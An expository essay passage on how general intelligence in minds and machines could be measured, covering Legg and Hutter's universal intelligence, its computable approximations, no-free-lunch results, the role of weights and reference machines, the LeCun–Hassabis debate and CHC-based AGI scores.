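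| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's V | Specialist's V | Learner's share of Υ | Specialist's share of Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| The paying button follows a short cycle | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0188 | 0.0031 |
| Board game | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | | | 0.2438 | 0.0291 |

The learner's score is more than eight times the specialist's. Playing the board game perfectly adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score, and the agent could gain as much by raising its V in the simplest environment by 0.004. Legg and Hutter wanted roughly this result. By their reasoning, Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it plays chess and cannot exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. They rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

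They checked that more flexible versions of that basic program would rank higher. In one environment, an agent earns a reward only by doing something different from what it did last time, so it must remember its previous action. In another, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, sliding down on the next turn earns 16 times the reward for resting, so the agent must look two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

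The example leaves out infinitely many environments. The three in the table have a combined weight of 0.28, so the others could have up to 0.72. With that much weight on the others, the specialist would overtake the learner if it scored about 0.3 higher on average across them. The total also hides uneven performance, since someone who saw only the specialist's 0.0291 could not tell that it had a perfect score in any environment.

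*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weights. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. This neglect is not enough for an objection, because any weights with a finite sum will neglect nearly all of an infinite list. The objection is strongest if the abilities we most associate with intelligence, such as doing science or running a household, matter mainly in the neglected environments.

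Υ depends only on an agent's results, so a giant look-up table could score very well. The philosopher Ned Block had used such a table as an objection to the Turing test. Legg and Hutter reply that they care about the machine's ability to solve a huge range of problems. They also give no extra credit for efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

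### The methane engineer takes the test

Most of the methane engineer's handicaps disappear in this framework. An action is only a symbol, so the engineer can choose "left" even if it has nothing to move. It needs no English and no experience of kitchens. It also doesn't have to think at human speed, because the environment waits for each reply. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, observe that Stephen Hawking's slow, limited means of output would have severely hindered him on conventional intelligence tests. In Legg and Hutter's framework, he and a fast typist who chose the same actions would get the same score.

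The engineer still needs a channel through which it can tell the observations apart, send actions that the examiners can tell apart, and notice the reward. Radio pulses would work for all three, but the choice of code could affect the engineer's performance, as the scrambled optic nerve affects the child's sight in LeCun's thought experiment. In the formal theory, a scrambled version of an environment is another environment, usually with a slightly longer program. The sum therefore includes both versions, but a practical examiner has to pick one.

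The reward is harder to translate. People will play for points if someone asks them to, but an alien might not care about points, and the examiners would have to find something it wanted. Legg and Hutter concede that rewards in people, such as the pain of touching something hot, are internal and perhaps belong to the agent. They put the reward in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum. Because their measure needs someone outside the agent to specify the reward, McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether that choice must be arbitrary and proposes a different measure.

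An intelligent alien that ignored the offered reward would score about as badly as one that could not learn, so the test would give a false negative. Legg and Hutter reply that the intelligence of an agent with no goals would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That reply does not cover an alien engineer that ignores our goals but runs a refinery in pursuit of its own. Anyone who watched it would have evidence of intelligence that the test had missed.

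### Weights for a particular setting

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, thought that Legg and Hutter's measure was too far from the intelligence of people and practical machines, which combine some universality with specialisation for particular environments and goals. His alternative, "pragmatic general intelligence", weights goals and environments by how likely they are in the setting that matters. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the definition. Leaving out a term that matches each goal to a suitable length of time, it is

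Π(π) = Σ<sub>μ,g</sub> ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal *g* in that environment, and V is how fully the agent is expected to achieve the goal. A kitchen is one environment whether the goal is to make coffee or find a lost ring, whereas Legg and Hutter would treat the kitchen with each goal as a separate environment.

Someone buying a household robot could give homes a high weight and methane refineries none. The engineer's colleagues would do the reverse, and each measure would be reasonable for its purpose. If a designer put all the weight on American houses and the goal of making coffee, the formula would reduce to the coffee test. Pragmatic general intelligence is therefore still biased towards particular settings, but the designer has to write the bias down, so other people can dispute it. Goertzel had already looked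 for weights between these extremes. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he based a definition on embodied agents that communicate with one another, hoping to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism".

A second version of the measure divides achievement by the computing resources the agent used. An agent that achieves 0.8 of a goal with 100 units of computation gets 0.008, while one that achieves 0.6 with 10 units gets 0.06. Legg and Hutter's rat is an argument against this. A buyer who pays for the electricity might still prefer Goertzel's version, so the dispute is partly over whether the measure should take computing resources into account.

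Goertzel also proposed an entropy-based measure of breadth, which is high when an agent's competence is spread evenly over many situations. If the situations have equal weights, an agent equally competent in four of them and incompetent in the rest has a breadth of log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, and one competent in a single situation has 0. The measure uses only the proportions of competence across situations, so an agent that is equally bad at everything has the greatest possible breadth, and breadth is informative only alongside a measure of how well the agent performs.

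### Why nobody can compute the score

To find an environment's K with certainty, we would have to run every shorter program and see whether it produced the same environment. Some of those programs never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. An examiner who finds a 40-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 40, but may never be able to rule out a shorter program that is still running. Even an examiner who knew every K would have an infinite number of environments to test.

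Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not have to be a usable test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. In practice they use a finite set of statistical tests, but if they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Likewise, Legg and Hutter would rather improve the tests of intelligence than weaken the definition.

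The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a computable measure of complexity, usually written Kt. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program takes. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that does the same job in 4 steps has a total of 25 + 2 = 27, so it counts as the simpler description. Once an examiner has found a program with a total of 30, they can abandon any other program still running after 2<sup>30</sup> steps, because its total must be higher than 30.

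José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had used this idea in 1998 for the C-test, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Finding these complexities takes a lot of computation, with over 2 trillion programs to run to find one 15-symbol program. Legg and Hutter admired the test but thought it too passive, since continuing a sequence never requires exploring or dealing with the consequences of an action. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) recommends games as test environments and suggests giving more weight to those that run quickly on a computer.

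### Random programs as test environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a way to avoid calculating K. They picked programs by generating random bits, which makes each program half as likely to come up for every extra bit of length. The simple environments then appear more often, and the examiner can take an ordinary average of the agent's scores without adding any weights. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ:

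AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> V̂(π, p<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are the random programs and V̂ is the reward the agent actually earned in one trial.

Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with just eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. In each round, the program read the agent's actions and wrote out an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, because in practice a program that runs too long is as useless as one that never stops. About 90 per cent of programs finished in time. They also ran every program twice, once with the sign of each reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

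Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as the researchers had expected. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns which action brings the most reward in each situation, scored higher, with the more sophisticated versions doing better. An approximation of AIXI scored highest. It did relatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. The results were similar when the researchers changed details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape.

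An examiner can therefore estimate something like Υ, but the fact that the agents ranked as expected is modest evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. All the agents were simple programs, most of them designed to learn from rewards in this way, and no person took the test. Nearly 40 per cent of the environments came from programs of 10 symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs under 5 symbols uninteresting, while many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them, and a person taking the test might understand those no better.

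### People against a simple learning program

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an "anytime" test that adapts its difficulty to the agent. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues used a simplified version in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), giving people and a machine the same fixed series of abstract exercises.

Each exercise took place on a small network of cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around it in repeating patterns and left rewards or penalties in the cells they visited. The player saw the whole network but had to learn which character to follow and which to avoid. The seven exercises each had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 moves. The average reward could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn about 0.

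Twenty people from a university department, including doctoral students and teaching staff, took the test. They saw coloured squares, meaningless symbols for the characters, and arrows for rewards and penalties. The researchers avoided symbols such as a skull and crossbones, which would have revealed which character was Evil. The machine ran Q-learning and received the same information in the form of data.

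Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a lead of 0.05 for the people to a lead of 0.09 for Q-learning. The experiment is too small to show that they were equal, but a large human advantage on these exercises is unlikely. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, as estimated by each pattern's compressed size. The correlation between complexity and score was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

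Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they blamed the test. They seem to have rejected the result because people did not outscore the algorithm, which looks like the mistake that a non-human measure was supposed to prevent. Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

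But there is reason to doubt the test even without assuming that people should come first. A person can learn a language, repair a pump or plan a journey, and a basic Q-learning program with a small table can do none of these. An environment could include any of these tasks, so if a test across a wide range of environments gives the person and the program the same score, its range is probably too narrow. The same argument would apply if the methane engineer had tied with Q-learning.

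The exercises were narrow. Good and Evil repeated their patterns whatever the player did, so players gained nothing by negotiating with them or setting traps. People's lifetime of knowledge was almost useless, while the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning to find one that suited this kind of exercise. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mostly blamed the weighting, which favours very simple patterns and, they argued, rules out rich interaction even in complex environments. They wanted more weight on environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and deal with one another. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also noted that the experiment differed greatly from Legg and Hutter's definition because its environments were small random networks rather than random programs, so the result counts against this test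 more than against Υ.

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, still aimed for a common test that could apply to people, other animals, machines and even collectives. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, had several learning programs cooperate or compete in the same environment. The difficulty of such a test depends partly on how intelligent the other agents are. Legg himself later worked on a framework that compares AI with people.

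### Language models as examiners

Recent projects use language models to make the test environments. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a system that generates them at about $4.12 each, and reports how seven language models performed in 36 of them. The researchers did not calculate the environments' complexities, which made one of their results hard to interpret. The models averaged 40.69 per cent in environments where descriptions had the reverse of their usual meaning, which was higher than in environments with normal descriptions. When the researchers reversed only the descriptions and kept the rules the same, the models did worse. They concluded that the original reversed environments had probably been simpler.

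*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) reintroduces complexity in C-test ONE, a successor to the C-test. The test-taker again continues a sequence, but the reference machine is a language model and the programs are phrases in ordinary English. One item begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

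The difficulty of an item is a version of Levin's Kt:

Kt = min<sub>p</sub> [ −log<sub>2</sub> P(p | sequence so far) + log<sub>2</sub> (tokens used) ].

Here *p* is a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly, and P is the probability the model gives to that hint after seeing the sequence. Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes, so their number stands in for running time. A hint with high probability adds few bits. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, as it can with the odd numbers, the hint adds nothing and only the running time counts.

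A weak model can set questions for a strong one by starting with a rule and producing a sequence from it, which is much easier than finding the rule from the sequence. The weak model must also check that no other rule of similar complexity fits the sequence. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check because the next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the one before, but d if every letter after the first appears twice.

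Of 151 items, 51 passed every check when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on a modest graphics card. Twelve language models took the test, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). Hernández-Orallo fitted an S-shaped curve for each model, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their scales of demands. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the curve fell below a one-in-three chance of success at a difficulty of 190 bits, while the hardest item was at 380. The test could therefore measure stronger models, although it has few items in the upper range of difficulty.

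C-test ONE is still passive, so Legg and Hutter's complaint about the original applies to it too. It also relies on human culture, which they tried to avoid. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and that Western culture dominates them. He contrasts his approach with SuperARC, another recent test that treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses mostly sequences of 0s and 1s. The methane engineer could attempt those sequences after a short explanation, but it would have to study our geography before it could get from Montenegro to Albania. Hernández-Orallo says examiners can adapt his test to another culture by changing the models that write the items and calculate their difficulty. For the engineer, they would need a language model trained on its own people's writing.

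## Why the choice of weights decides the ranking

Any single score for general intelligence needs a weight for each task, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two minds. Suppose examiners test two minds on household chores, mathematical proofs and running a chemical plant. Mind A is a household robot with a little education in other subjects. Mind B is the methane engineer, with some months of practice steering a machine around a human kitchen.

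| Class of problem | A's score | B's score | Weights chosen by a family | Weights chosen by a research institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mathematical proofs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Running a chemical plant | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | | A 0.64, B 0.48 | A 0.38, B 0.66 |

With the family's weights, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64, and B's is 0.48. With the institute's weights, B leads by 0.66 to 0.38, although neither candidate's abilities have changed.

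Even when every class has equal weight, the ranking depends on how the examiners divide tasks into classes, because the division determines how much each kind of task counts. With chores as a single class, B leads by 0.60 to 0.47. Suppose the examiners instead list cooking, cleaning and laundry as separate classes, and each candidate scores the same on all three as it did on chores. There are now five classes with a weight of 0.2 each, so chores have 0.6 of the total and A again leads by 0.64 to 0.48.

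### A mind that is better at everything

The weights don't affect how two minds rank if one scores higher in every class. A third candidate, C, with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, beats both A and B under any positive weights, because every term in C's sum is larger. If each of two minds leads in at least one class, whoever chooses the weights can put either one ahead by giving nearly all the weight to a class in which it leads.

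Economists call an option Pareto optimal if every alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the idea to agents, treating performance in each environment as a separate respect. Agents A and B are both Pareto optimal until C is added to the comparison.

C's lead may not last if the examiners divide the classes more finely. C could average 0.95 on chores and still iron worse than A, and someone choosing a mind to work in a laundry would then prefer A. If the examiners keep dividing until each environment is its own class, no mind is better than another at everything. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for the set of all computable environments in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If two agents act differently after the same experience, one short program can reproduce that experience, then give the full reward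 for ever if the agent does what the first agent would do, and nothing otherwise. Another program can do the same for the second agent. A chess grandmaster therefore beats a thermostat in some environments and loses to it in others, and the grandmaster ranks higher overall only because of the weights.

### Equal weights and no free lunch

An examiner might try to avoid bias by giving every possible problem the same weight. This is possible if the number of problems is finite, but every candidate then gets the same score. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result of this kind in 1997 for methods that search for the best of many options. Wolpert had already proved one for methods that learn from examples. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

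For example, suppose each of four lamps in a row is either on or off, so there are 16 possible rows. A candidate sees the first three lamps and predicts the fourth. Whatever it sees, two rows fit, one with the last lamp on and one with it off, and its prediction is right for one of them. Every candidate therefore scores 8 out of 16, whether it predicts that three lit lamps will be followed by a lit one or a dark one.

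The tie depends on the examiner scoring only predictions about lamps the candidate has not seen, since otherwise a candidate with a good memory would beat one without. It also depends on all 16 rows having equal weight. If the all-on and all-off rows instead have a quarter of the weight each and the other 14 rows share the remaining half, a candidate that expects the fourth lamp to match the third scores 0.71, and one that expects the opposite scores 0.29.

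Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when equally weighted problems produce a tie. It happens only if shuffling which answer goes with which question, in any problem in the set, always gives another problem in the set. Maps of hills fail this condition because neighbouring points on a hillside have similar heights, so shuffling the heights usually produces something that isn't a map of a hill. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem people care about in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

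The theorems therefore don't show that all minds are equally good in our world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that they are "in no sense" a recommendation to use equal weights. But he adds that we can't choose a method just from knowing that real problems are not equally likely. His formula for a method's performance multiplies the probability of each problem by how well the method does on it, then adds up the results. The totals for A and B are calculated the same way, so a method gets a high total when it does well on the problems it is likely to meet.

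Scientists usually choose between methods by testing each one on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best, a procedure called cross-validation. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the one that does *worst*. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Everyone prefers the first scientist, so everyone must be assuming something about which problems the world contains. According to Wolpert, nobody has managed to state that assumption mathematically.

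Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, overlooks the role of the weights. He claims that an agent combining the abilities of 2020's AI systems would outperform any person on average across all possible problems. He says the no-free-lunch theorems would not apply to this agent because it could choose between many algorithms. But a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, which is why Wolpert's two scientists tie. If all problems are weighted equally, the combined agent would tie with a person and with random guessing. He may be right under other weights, but he doesn't specify any.

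Yampolskiy quotes one reason to reject equal weights. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is a specialised environment, so the problems that arise in it are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Yampolskiy also cites Max Tegmark and colleagues, who attribute part of the success of neural networks to the simple patterns that the laws of physics tend to produce. This supports giving simple problems more weight.

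### Choosing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit in an environment's shortest program. Wolpert regards a preference for short programs as another assumption about which problems are likely. Measuring program length also requires choosing a machine, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it.

A program written for one universal machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it. Changing the reference machine can therefore lengthen the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. When the task is to predict a sequence of symbols, a worse machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, which hardly matter if the sequence is long enough. An environment's weight is more sensitive, because a translator of only 20 bits can change it by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about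 a million.

Leike and Hutter looked for the worst effects a choice of machine could have, using a version of the Legg–Hutter measure that discounts future rewards. They described their results as "entirely negative".

AIXI, the theoretical top scorer under one choice of weights, can score close to zero under another. It must take some action on its first turn. Suppose an environment gives zero reward for ever after that action and full reward for ever after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that takes any other first action scores at least 0.99, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards.

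AIXI is ideal only for a particular reference machine. It fails here because its design uses one reference machine and the test uses another. An AIXI designed for the rigged machine would choose a different first action and score very well.

Leike and Hutter also showed how to make an ordinary policy look brilliant, using what they called a dogmatic prior. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. Then imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but pays zero for ever once it does anything else. In symbols, the new mixture of environments is

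ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ν is the threatening environment, ξ is the original mixture of all environments, and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, an agent that believes in this mixture expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It also never finds out whether the threat is real, because an obedient agent sees the same things either way.

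By choosing ε small enough, we can bring the do-nothing policy's score as close as we like to the maximum on the new scale. The same construction works for any other computable policy, including a terrible one. An AIXI whose designers gave it a dogmatic prior in favour of a terrible policy would follow that policy, and so score close to the minimum on the original scale. A sequence predictor recovers from a bad choice of machine because it receives the correct answers whatever it predicts, whereas an agent that avoids exploring because it expects a bad outcome never sees the evidence that would correct it.

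These proofs show what some machine could do, and an examiner would be unlikely to pick such a machine by accident. In Legg and Veness's test, small changes to the machine made little difference. An examiner could also inspect a rigged machine and reject it, but would need a rule for doing so, and the rules researchers have tried don't work well.

One possible restriction is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated the translator lengths for their rigged machines. With ε at 0.01, a program for the original machine needs about 7 extra bits to run on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing. A limit on translator length would therefore allow some rigged machines. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine,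 which is the original problem.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a standard machine. He proposed that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate. He imagined universal computers emulating one another at random, with a machine appearing often if others could emulate it with short programs. If the proportion of time spent on each machine converged, the proportions would measure how natural the machines were. He proved that they do not converge over the set of all computers, and he thought the reason suggested that every other attempt would fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller class of computers can help, but then somebody has to choose the class.

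Another way to avoid choosing weights is to stop averaging across environments and require only that an agent's results approach the best possible ones, on average over time, in every environment. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that meets this standard whatever the reference machine, but it explores so much that it takes actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent that falls into a well it can't escape can also meet the standard, as long as it then does the best anyone could do from there.

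### Whether every single score is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to single scores without using any theory of computation. They imagine someone who lists all the types of task, weights them, measures a system on each and combines the results. The formula could be nonlinear, so that serious incompetence at an important task sharply lowers the total. One such formula, "Model X", might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be another, "Model Y", that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

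The choice of weights matters most in cases like that of the methane engineer, who is far better than the robot at proofs and far worse at chores. It matters little when different abilities go together. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, so someone who leads on one set of weights will usually lead on another, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this is at best a fact about humans.

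Their argument does not make every comparison arbitrary. Model X and Model Y could give a person very different scores and still both rank the person above Deep Blue. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imply this when they concede that chess machines are narrower than people. The arbitrariness is serious when two minds have different strengths, or when a definition of AGI sets a pass mark, such as 3.5, that a system reaches under one model but not another.

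Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a related claim formally. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Without these, he argues, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false. To prove that the probabilities matter, he takes a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system can meet the definition if all the probability is on the first task, but fails if it is all on the second. The proof is easy because his definition already includes the probabilities. Someone who believes in a kind of generality that doesn't depend on them would reject the definition, so the theorem wouldn't persuade them.

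Majumdar also argues that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution of tasks can disqualify a system as AGI. His proof doesn't establish this, because it uses a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 3 per cent. To raise its failure rate above 5 per cent, an examiner would have to shift about 2.1 per cent of the weight onto a task it fails, since 0.979 × 3 + 2.1 ≈ 5. A much smaller shift would disqualify a system that had only just passed. The size of the shift required is therefore a useful measure of how secure a pass is.

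Majumdar also proves that a system's expected score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. If we treat each class in the opening example as one task, A can guarantee 0.2 and B can guarantee 0.3, so B ranks higher without any choice of weights. But if the examiners add a task that neither candidate can do at all, both guarantees fall to zero and the candidates tie.

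### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Much of their disagreement was about which problems should count, though neither mentioned weights. The technology news site The Decoder describes the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". People are bad at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

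Hassabis conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem means any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, referring to Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. He also thought it more remarkable that people had invented everything from chess and science to the Boeing 747 than that they played chess imperfectly.

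In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues responded to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and argue that if they are, people still have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

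The appeal to Turing machines is weak. A person with enough paper could follow any computer program by hand, but a laptop with nothing installed can also run any program, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. And at one step per second, a person would need about 32 years to run a program that takes a billion steps to choose a chess move. Hassabis uses "learning" to mean discovering a program from examples, which is much harder than running one. Even with unlimited time, a learner has to guess which of the rules that fit its data is right, and as the lamp example showed, no way of guessing is best for every possible rule.

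The "tiny sliver" argument gives equal weight to every possible rule for turning inputs into answers, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, and people could never represent more than a minute fraction of them. But nearly all these rules are patternless lists that a mind could only memorise. When all rules count equally, every finite machine is extremely specialised, including any AI, so the argument doesn't show that humans are unusually specialised.

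Goldfeder and colleagues also ask whether Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is "actually any good at chess". They answer that he is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. This is a fair point about skill, but generality is about how many different things a mind can do or learn. Someone who plays mediocre chess, speaks three languages and can fix a boiler has modest abilities over a wide range. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", so part of the dispute is whether to call such a range "general".

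LeCun's side has a stronger argument when it says that people choose the tests. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that researchers define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the perfect example of it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform, because other tasks would be pointless. Leaving a task out of a weighted average gives it a weight of zero, so the tasks people are worst at can't lower the human score.

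Chollet gives some examples of these failures. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. People also can't visualise four dimensions. We know about these gaps, often because machines or other animals do better, so it's too strong to say that we can't perceive our blind spots. There could be many we haven't found, but nobody can estimate how many or how much they matter.

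Hassabis's point about invention avoids some of this bias. The aeroplane is a better example than chess, which people designed for people to play, because air behaves the same way whoever designs the wing, and evolution did not prepare hunter-gatherers to build jets. But nobody could build a 747 alone, so the aeroplane is evidence of what human societies can do with writing, tools and centuries of accumulated knowledge, whereas most definitions of AGI compare a machine with individual people.

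Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against generality as a goal, saying that a system that concentrates limited energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many. They present this as a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but it is a separate claim, since the theorem doesn't involve energy and requires equal weights. The claim isn't always true in practice because learning one task can help with another, as the success of OpenAI's Astra at handling objects suggests. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, but the definition doesn't require this, since it grades agents by degree. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a goal based on how quickly a system can learn important tasks.

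### Choosing weights for a purpose

Someone with a specific purpose can often choose weights without settling any of this, as Goertzel's pragmatic measure allows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but a passenger can reasonably give those environments a weight of zero.

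Examiners should then report how far the weights could change before the ranking did. In the opening example, A is ahead of B by 0.6 on chores and behind by 0.6 on proofs and 0.4 on running the plant. A therefore wins whenever chores have more than half the weight, and B wins whenever they have less than 40 per cent, however the examiners divide the rest. Between those limits, the result depends on the other two weights. A family that would give chores anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent of the weight can choose A without agreeing on a figure. A committee whose members would give chores anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent has no agreed ranking, and publishing one would mislead people.

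Errors in the scores also change these limits. A and B tie when chores have about 45 per cent of the weight and the examiners split the rest evenly between proofs and the plant. If A's true score on chores is 0.8 instead of the measured 0.9, they tie at 50 per cent.

Counting how many sets of weights favour each candidate also requires a choice of weights. If we pick the three weights at random, with every combination equally likely, B wins 70 per cent of the time, but the family has no reason to treat every combination as equally likely. Wolpert proved that this approach cannot rank search methods at all when the problems include every possible function, because averaging over all possible sets of weights gives every method the same score.

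Majumdar allows a claim about AGI to name a range of task distributions instead of just one. A developer could say, for example, that a system meets the standard whenever office work makes up 30 to 70 per cent of its tasks, and others could then test it at both ends of that range. Some purposes require the score on a single task instead of any average, such as when a regulator is worried that a system could design a dangerous virus.

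## Scores anchored to human cognitive abilities

A definition of AGI has to cover many skills. Psychologists have spent a century sorting human abilities into kinds, and some AI researchers now take their tasks from that work. Their tests compare machines with people on separate abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, rather than on whole tasks such as making coffee or earning a degree. The best known of these tests comes from *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper that defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

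### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Its list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. Researchers gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, because people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without consulting psychologists.

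Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points, so that 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
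| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
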